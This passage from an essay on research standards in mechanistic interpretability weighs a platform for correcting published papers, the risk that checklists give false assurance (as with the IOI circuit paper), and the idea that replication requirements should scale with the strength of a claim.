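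Small mistakes would also be easier to fix. A footnote in the reply to Makelov and colleagues gets the effect of rescaling backwards, and Lin and Liu give the wrong number of heads for the IOI circuit. Neither error deserves its own paper, but both can mislead a reader who has no reason to check.

The platform's main weakness is that it depends on active users, whom Lan and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet recruited. Forums already allow comments on any result, but the founder of the replication group doubts that enough outsiders will examine a paper closely or that its authors will keep correcting it. The platform would organize and preserve the criticism that people already write, but it would not by itself pay anyone to spend weeks rebuilding an experiment, so it would complement funded replication rather than replace it. Only the developers of a private model can repeat work done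 on it, so neither the platform nor funded replication can help much with those models.

### False assurance and the need for exploration

A common objection to checklists is that researchers will learn to satisfy them without doing better work. The IOI paper shows how this could happen even when researchers are honest. It reported tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality, so it would have satisfied most checklists of its time. Yet its faithfulness score turned out to depend heavily on the ablation procedure. The completeness test had also partly failed, which a reader who saw only three ticked boxes would not have known.

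Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory statements. That leaves the work to reviewers, who already lack time. Lan and colleagues would treat guidelines as one consideration among many and never as proof of quality. Bai and colleagues similarly think that passing their own system guarantees little, though a failure shows something specific to fix.

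This asymmetry is the best answer to the objection. A result that doesn't beat a random network has a definite problem, however good the rest of the work is. Papers should therefore report the numerical result of each check, not just that it was done. Reviewers can also verify a number by running the code, which they can't do with a ticked box on a checklist.

The other main objection is that the field is too young for standards. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons, SAE features or larger subspaces are the right units of analysis, and a rule written in 2023 might have required every paper to report SAE reconstruction scores, which later proved a poor guide. Lan and colleagues agree that the field benefited from a free-form start, but think it has enough experience to begin setting minimal requirements. They point to a standard that biologists agreed on in 2001 for experiments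 with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It listed the minimum information to report about an experiment and left researchers free to choose what to study.

Some rules in the table would hinder exploration more than others. Stating that a result comes from one seed takes no extra computation, and rerunning a fast circuit-discovery method on 100 resampled datasets is easy with GPT-2 small. But retraining a dictionary of 34 million features with several seeds could cost more than the original study, and requiring it would leave work on dictionaries that large to the richest companies or stop it altogether.

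It therefore makes sense for the requirements to grow with the claim. A forum post that presents an odd feature as a lead needs little more than a description that others can follow, and Anthropic already publishes some results as preliminary updates. A paper that claims to have found *the* mechanism of a behaviour should test that claim on fresh samples and compare it with a null model and at least one named rival explanation. If a company cites an interpretability result as a reason to release a model, outsiders could reasonably ask for an independent replication as well, because a mistake then affects people who never read the paper.
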